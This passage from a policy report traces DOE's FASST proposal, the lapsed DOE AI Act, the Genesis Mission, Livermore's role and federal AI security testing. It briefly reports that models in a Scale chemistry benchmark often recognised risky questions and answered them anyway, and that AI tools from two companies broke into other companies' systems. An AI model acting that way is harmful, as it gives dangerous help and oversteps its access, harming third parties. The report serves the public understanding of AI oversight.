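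The best public evidence that Livermore helps test AI for security risks is its membership in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The AI Safety Institute set up the taskforce in November 2024 to coordinate work across the government. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists Livermore as one of ten DOE laboratories in it, alongside the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming.

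The announcement does not describe each laboratory's role. Anthropic likewise thanks "DOE national laboratories" for their work on the nuclear classifier without naming them. Some of Livermore's specialists were probably involved, given the laboratory's weapons work, but no public document confirms this.

### Who tests models in late 2026

NIST's center now has the broadest role. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It also leads the TRAINS taskforce, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's updated announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.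 By October 2026 the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

That month the company Scale AI published a chemistry test that it had developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test's 600 questions, which cover knowledge that can be used for good or harm. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them. About 30 leading models generally answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds correctly. Models often recognized that a question was risky and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The scores do not measure how much a model adds to what a novice could learn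 elsewhere. The project suggests that chemical testing depends less on DOE than nuclear testing does, since the center built this test with a private company.

The National Security Agency (NSA) leads the testing of AI for hacking risks. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, created a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. Developers can choose to give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The law firm A&O Shearman does not list DOE among the agencies that designed the voluntary framework or advised on it.

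Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration finished the details in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

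The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments. Livermore is such a center, but the paper's four named candidates include no DOE laboratories.

NNSA's role in testing AI for nuclear risks dates from the 2024 memorandum, and its known work with Anthropic depends on the company's consent. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal, would give DOE's laboratories a larger role. The laboratories would work with NIST and the defense, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as DOE already does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners inside the companies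 would check that developers followed the rules.

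## The bill, the money and the Genesis Mission

The president could order DOE to test AI models, but only Congress could fund a program of FASST's size. On 10 July 2024, six days before DOE published its roadmap, Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska introduced the DOE AI Act, which would have written FASST and its four pillars into law. Manchin chaired the Senate's energy committee, which handled the bill.

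### Twelve billion dollars, then none

As the U.S. Senate first printed it, the bill authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. That annual amount was more than five times what DOE had requested for AI in fiscal year 2025. For comparison, DOE's entire Office of Science received $8.24 billion in fiscal year 2024.

DOE would have had 180 days to set up the program and three years to develop its models. Its laboratories would have competed to run at least eight AI centers. Each center would have received at least $30 million a year for five to seven years, renewable for five more. Eight centers at the minimum funding would have cost $240 million a year, a tenth of the total. Another tenth would have had to go to education and training, and DOE could have divided most of the rest among the pillars as it liked. Livermore could have competed for a center, but the bill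 did not guarantee it a center or any money.

The energy committee approved a revised bill on 19 November, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024), and sent it to the full Senate two days later. The new version kept FASST, the eight centers and a requirement to hire at least 500 researchers. It also called for at least one center on applied energy and some geographic spread. But it dropped the $2.4 billion, the $30 million per center and the share for training. The only money it still authorized was "such sums as may be necessary" for counterintelligence checks on certain foreign visitors to the laboratories.

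The sponsors made this cut themselves. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, which Manchin and Murkowski drafted to replace their own text, already lacks both sums. The committee would normally have explained such a change in a written report, but it issued none with the bill.

The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Energy and Natural Resources Committee Clears Record Amount of Pending Legislation* (2024) quotes Manchin's opening remarks at the November meeting, where he said he was "deeply concerned" about a national debt of more than $35 trillion. He said he would not let bills that cost the government money go beyond the committee unless someone found a way to pay for them. He praised the AI bill separately and did not say that the warning applied to it. The warning fits other bills on that day's agenda better, such as one to share offshore energy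 revenue with the states, because an authorization doesn't spend money by itself.

More likely, the sponsors wanted to make the bill easier to pass. Congress had only a few weeks left, and a $12 billion bill would have attracted objections. The sponsors had never advertised the price. *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research*, published by Senator Lisa Murkowski's office in July 2024, listed the bill's main provisions without mentioning the $2.4 billion, and quoted Manchin saying that using the existing laboratories would "safeguard taxpayer dollars".

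Despite the change, the U.S. Senate never voted on the bill, which it had placed on the calendar as No. 631 on 21 November. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, the day Manchin retired. Some web pages still describe the bill as active, including the March 2026 update of BABL AI's *U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance AI Research and Innovation*.

### The smaller House bill

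The House version, H.R. 9671, authorized $300 million a year for fiscal years 2025 through 2030, an eighth of the Senate's original yearly figure. The bill did not mention FASST. It called for at least two AI research institutes instead of eight centers and let universities, companies and state agencies apply for research money alongside the national laboratories.

The House bill also would have required less on AI risk. Like the Senate bill, it would have had DOE write a taxonomy of AI dangers, but it did not list any dangers that the taxonomy had to cover. It also did not create a separate program to evaluate and reduce them.

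The House Science Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 25 September 2024, a week after its introduction, after adding amendments on data centers and the public's electricity supply. AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act of 2024* (2024) lists no later action. The House bill might have been the easier compromise, since it had support from both parties in committee and would have authorized much less money. But it would have paid for a general research program rather than the dozen large models that FASST's planners wanted.

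### Why passage would not have paid for FASST

Dabbs (2024), in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*, wrote that the Senate bill "would provide" $2.4 billion a year. This common wording is misleading because an authorization sets up a program and may suggest how much to spend on it, but the money comes from a separate appropriation. Congress often appropriates less than it has authorized. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $9.5 billion for the Office of Science in fiscal 2024, but the office received $8.24 billion.

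DOE did not strictly need the bill to start FASST. A 2021 defense law had already established an AI research program at the department, and both bills built on it. Appropriators could therefore fund FASST without waiting for the DOE AI Act to pass.

*Senate Report 118-205*, which Senate appropriators issued in August 2024 to accompany the fiscal 2025 spending bill, recommended $100 million "to implement" FASST. It directed the Office of Science to coordinate the work with NNSA and Fu's office. It also recommended at least $160 million for AI across the Office of Science's programs.

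This was serious support, but for a much smaller program. A hundred million dollars would have covered three of the eight centers at the Senate bill's minimum, with almost nothing left for computers or models. The appropriators also worried about the cost and power consumption of future upgrades to DOE's leading computing facilities, and wanted a briefing on the department's plans before it committed any money to them.

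The House and Senate proposed similar budgets for the Office of Science's computing program, which had received $1.02 billion in 2024. The Senate committee proposed $1.15 billion, as the president had requested, and the House proposed $1.11 billion, according to a comparison by CRA (2024), an association of computing researchers. Neither proposal became law. In March 2025 Congress instead passed a continuing resolution that kept most spending for the rest of the fiscal year close to the 2024 level, and the $100 million for FASST in the Senate's bill was not enacted.

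Section 50404 of the reconciliation law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 gave DOE $150 million, available until the end of September 2026. It directed the department to have its laboratories work with industry to clean and structure scientific data for AI. It also required DOE to begin work on "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering, and to share models with researchers through an "American science cloud". These tasks closely match FASST's data and model pillars, though the law does not mention FASST.

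| Sum | What it was | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| $2.4 billion a year | Authorization in the Senate bill, July 2024 | The sponsors removed it, and the bill lapsed |
| $300 million a year | Authorization in the House bill, September 2024 | The bill lapsed |
| $455 million | DOE's request for AI, fiscal 2025 | Congress passed no regular spending bill that year |
| $100 million | Senate committee's recommendation for FASST, fiscal 2025 | It never became law |
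| $150 million | Appropriation for AI models and data, July 2025 | It became law, without FASST's name |

The $150 million is about a sixteenth of what the Senate bill first proposed for a single year. It could cover preparing data and building smaller scientific models, roughly what Lockwood had recommended, but not a dozen frontier models and the machines to train them.

### How the Genesis Mission differs from FASST

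President Trump created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. The order put the Secretary of Energy in charge of an "American Science and Security Platform" for AI research. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the platform as a system that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of IBM's research division, directs the mission.

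The order keeps FASST's data pillar almost intact. It directs DOE to combine the government's scientific data, open data and synthetic data generated on DOE's computers. It also includes companies' proprietary data, so DOE must settle who owns the results and how to protect trade secrets. In December 2025 DOE announced more than $320 million of investments, including an American Science Cloud and a consortium of laboratories to build AI models. Both follow the tasks in the reconciliation law.

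Computing changed the most, because companies now share the cost. In October 2025, shortly before the order, DOE announced partnerships with NVIDIA and Oracle to build two AI supercomputers at Argonne, Solstice and Equinox, and with AMD to build two at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, Lux and Discovery. Under FASST, the department would have bought most of its machines with appropriated money. The partnerships let it begin without the billions that Congress had declined to authorize. In return, the companies get a share of the computing time.

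DOE put the Argonne machines at a combined 110,000 NVIDIA Blackwell processors and 2,200 AI exaflops, more than twice Stevens's goal for 2030. That is 20 petaflops per processor, which NVIDIA reaches only with 4-bit arithmetic. The pair would have a peak of about 275 exaflops in the 16-bit arithmetic used to estimate El Capitan's training time. At the same assumed 35 percent of peak, they could train the trillion-parameter model in about two weeks instead of El Capitan's three months. DOE's plans therefore now include enough computing to train such models, although the leading companies have also advanced since 2024.

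The plan for models has broadened. The order still calls for foundation models for particular scientific fields, as Stevens and Spears did, but adds AI agents that explore possible designs, assess experimental results and run routine research tasks. In August 2026 DOE also launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative. This mixture is closer to Hoisie's "FASST 2.0", which relied on leading commercial models, than to the original plan for the laboratories to build a dozen models.

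FASST's planners had imagined hundreds or thousands of adapted models for its applications. Genesis instead organizes its work around national challenges in energy, nuclear science, national security, advanced technology and health. The Senate bill's deadlines for FASST had lapsed with the bill, but the order set new ones. It gave DOE 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show that an early version of the platform worked on at least one challenge.

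*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) gives the mission's main goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade, which would require growth of about 7 percent a year. Scientific productivity is hard to measure. Papers and patents are easy to count, but AI can produce more of both without adding much new knowledge. A narrower target, such as the time needed to find and test a new battery material, would be easier to check.

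### What happened to safety

Genesis differs most from FASST on safety. The Senate bill would have required DOE to study AI alignment, which it defined as research that "aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions". It would also have required a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks, including deception and unwanted autonomy. Executive Order 14363 contains no similar requirements.

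The order requires DOE to run the platform under federal rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, to vet outside users, and to make them follow privacy and export-control rules. These are sensible protections against spies and thieves, and they address Kaushik's worry that a model trained on secret data would be an attractive target. But they do little to stop the AI itself from behaving badly or giving dangerous help to an authorized user.

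This omission matters more under Genesis than it would have under FASST, because Genesis relies more on agents. An agent that controls laboratory equipment could cause an accident before anyone notices its mistake, whereas a model that proposes a wrong compound wastes a chemist's time.

NNSA and the Commerce Department already have programs to test models for weapons and cyber risks, which is a good reason not to build a second general testing program at DOE. But those programs mostly examine companies' models before release. DOE still needs to test its own combinations of models, robots and restricted data, which nobody else has.

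Like DOE's earlier AI mandate, Genesis began with an executive order. A later president could revoke that order, as President Trump revoked President Biden's.

### Livermore's part in Genesis

The mission's technical director, Spears, came from Livermore and had made the laboratory's public case for FASST. His appointment helps explain why so much of the plan survived the change of administration. The mission's central method, in which AI combines simulations with experiments and then guides the next experiment, is the one his fusion team used before the 2022 ignition shot.

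On 22 July 2026 DOE chose the first large group of projects, 278 in all. Applications came from all 50 states, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Livermore leads 10 of the projects and has joined 19. It leads under 4 percent of the total, a modest share for such a large laboratory, but the competition extended well beyond DOE's own laboratories.

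Spears said in 2024 that FASST would need new machines separate from El Capitan. DOE agreed, but put none of the four supercomputers announced in October 2025 at Livermore. This makes some sense because El Capitan was less than a year into its classified work and the new machines were meant for a wide range of users. But it means Livermore's unclassified AI projects must use Tuolumne, commercial services or computers at other laboratories.

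Tri-Valley CAREs, a Livermore group that has campaigned against nuclear weapons since the 1980s, objects to the secrecy around Genesis and to the use of AI in weapons work. DOE's stated safeguards only partly answer these objections. Classification and access controls can keep weapons data away from adversaries, but they also keep the public from seeing how the laboratory uses AI in weapons research. The risk program in the Senate bill would not have solved this problem either, though DOE would have had to report to Congress on it every year.

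DOE could address some of the concern without revealing secrets by publishing how much Genesis money goes to weapons programs, which kinds of decisions require human approval, and whether independent specialists with clearances have reviewed the systems. Budil's remark that mistakes in weapons work have serious consequences is a good argument for independent review.

### Where the money comes from

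On the day DOE announced the 278 projects, the White House said federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission as a whole (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). DOE separately announced more than $800 million in commitments from its partners.

The original Senate bill would have authorized $12 billion in new money for one department, while the $5 billion consists of commitments from several agencies, so the two figures are not comparable. An agency can only commit money that Congress has given it or that it hopes to receive. Unless Congress adds to the total, a larger share for Genesis leaves less for other research.

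Overall federal research funding may well shrink. Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior science adviser, told lawmakers that same day that it would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for $7.1 billion for the Office of Science, a cut of about 14 percent from 2024. Congress instead provided $8.4 billion, an increase of 2 percent from 2024 that was probably below inflation.

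This is the background to reports that Gil's office has been diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed them in an interview with Zhang in November 2026. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. A materials scientist who wins a Genesis grant is still doing materials science, so DOE can reasonably say the money has stayed in the field. But a colleague whose research does not use AI may have less funding to apply for. The best test would be to compare what DOE spent on research outside Genesis in 2024 and in 2026, program by program.

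The department has shown that it can move money quickly. Holt and Normand (2025), in *Energy and Water Development*, a review for Congress, found that DOE's fiscal 2025 spending plan cut funding for wind, solar and hydrogen research to $108 million, from $625 million the year before. Those cuts fell outside the Office of Science and are not evidence that Genesis received the money, but they show that a budget total can hold steady while the research it funds changes substantially.

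DOE now writes "Super Intelligence" in some places where it used to write "AI", which will make the spending harder to follow. A search of its budgets for "AI" may miss some of the same work.

Genesis has fared much better than FASST, which never received an appropriation under its own name. Even so, by November 2026 Genesis director Gil had spent months asking Congress for more funding, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026).
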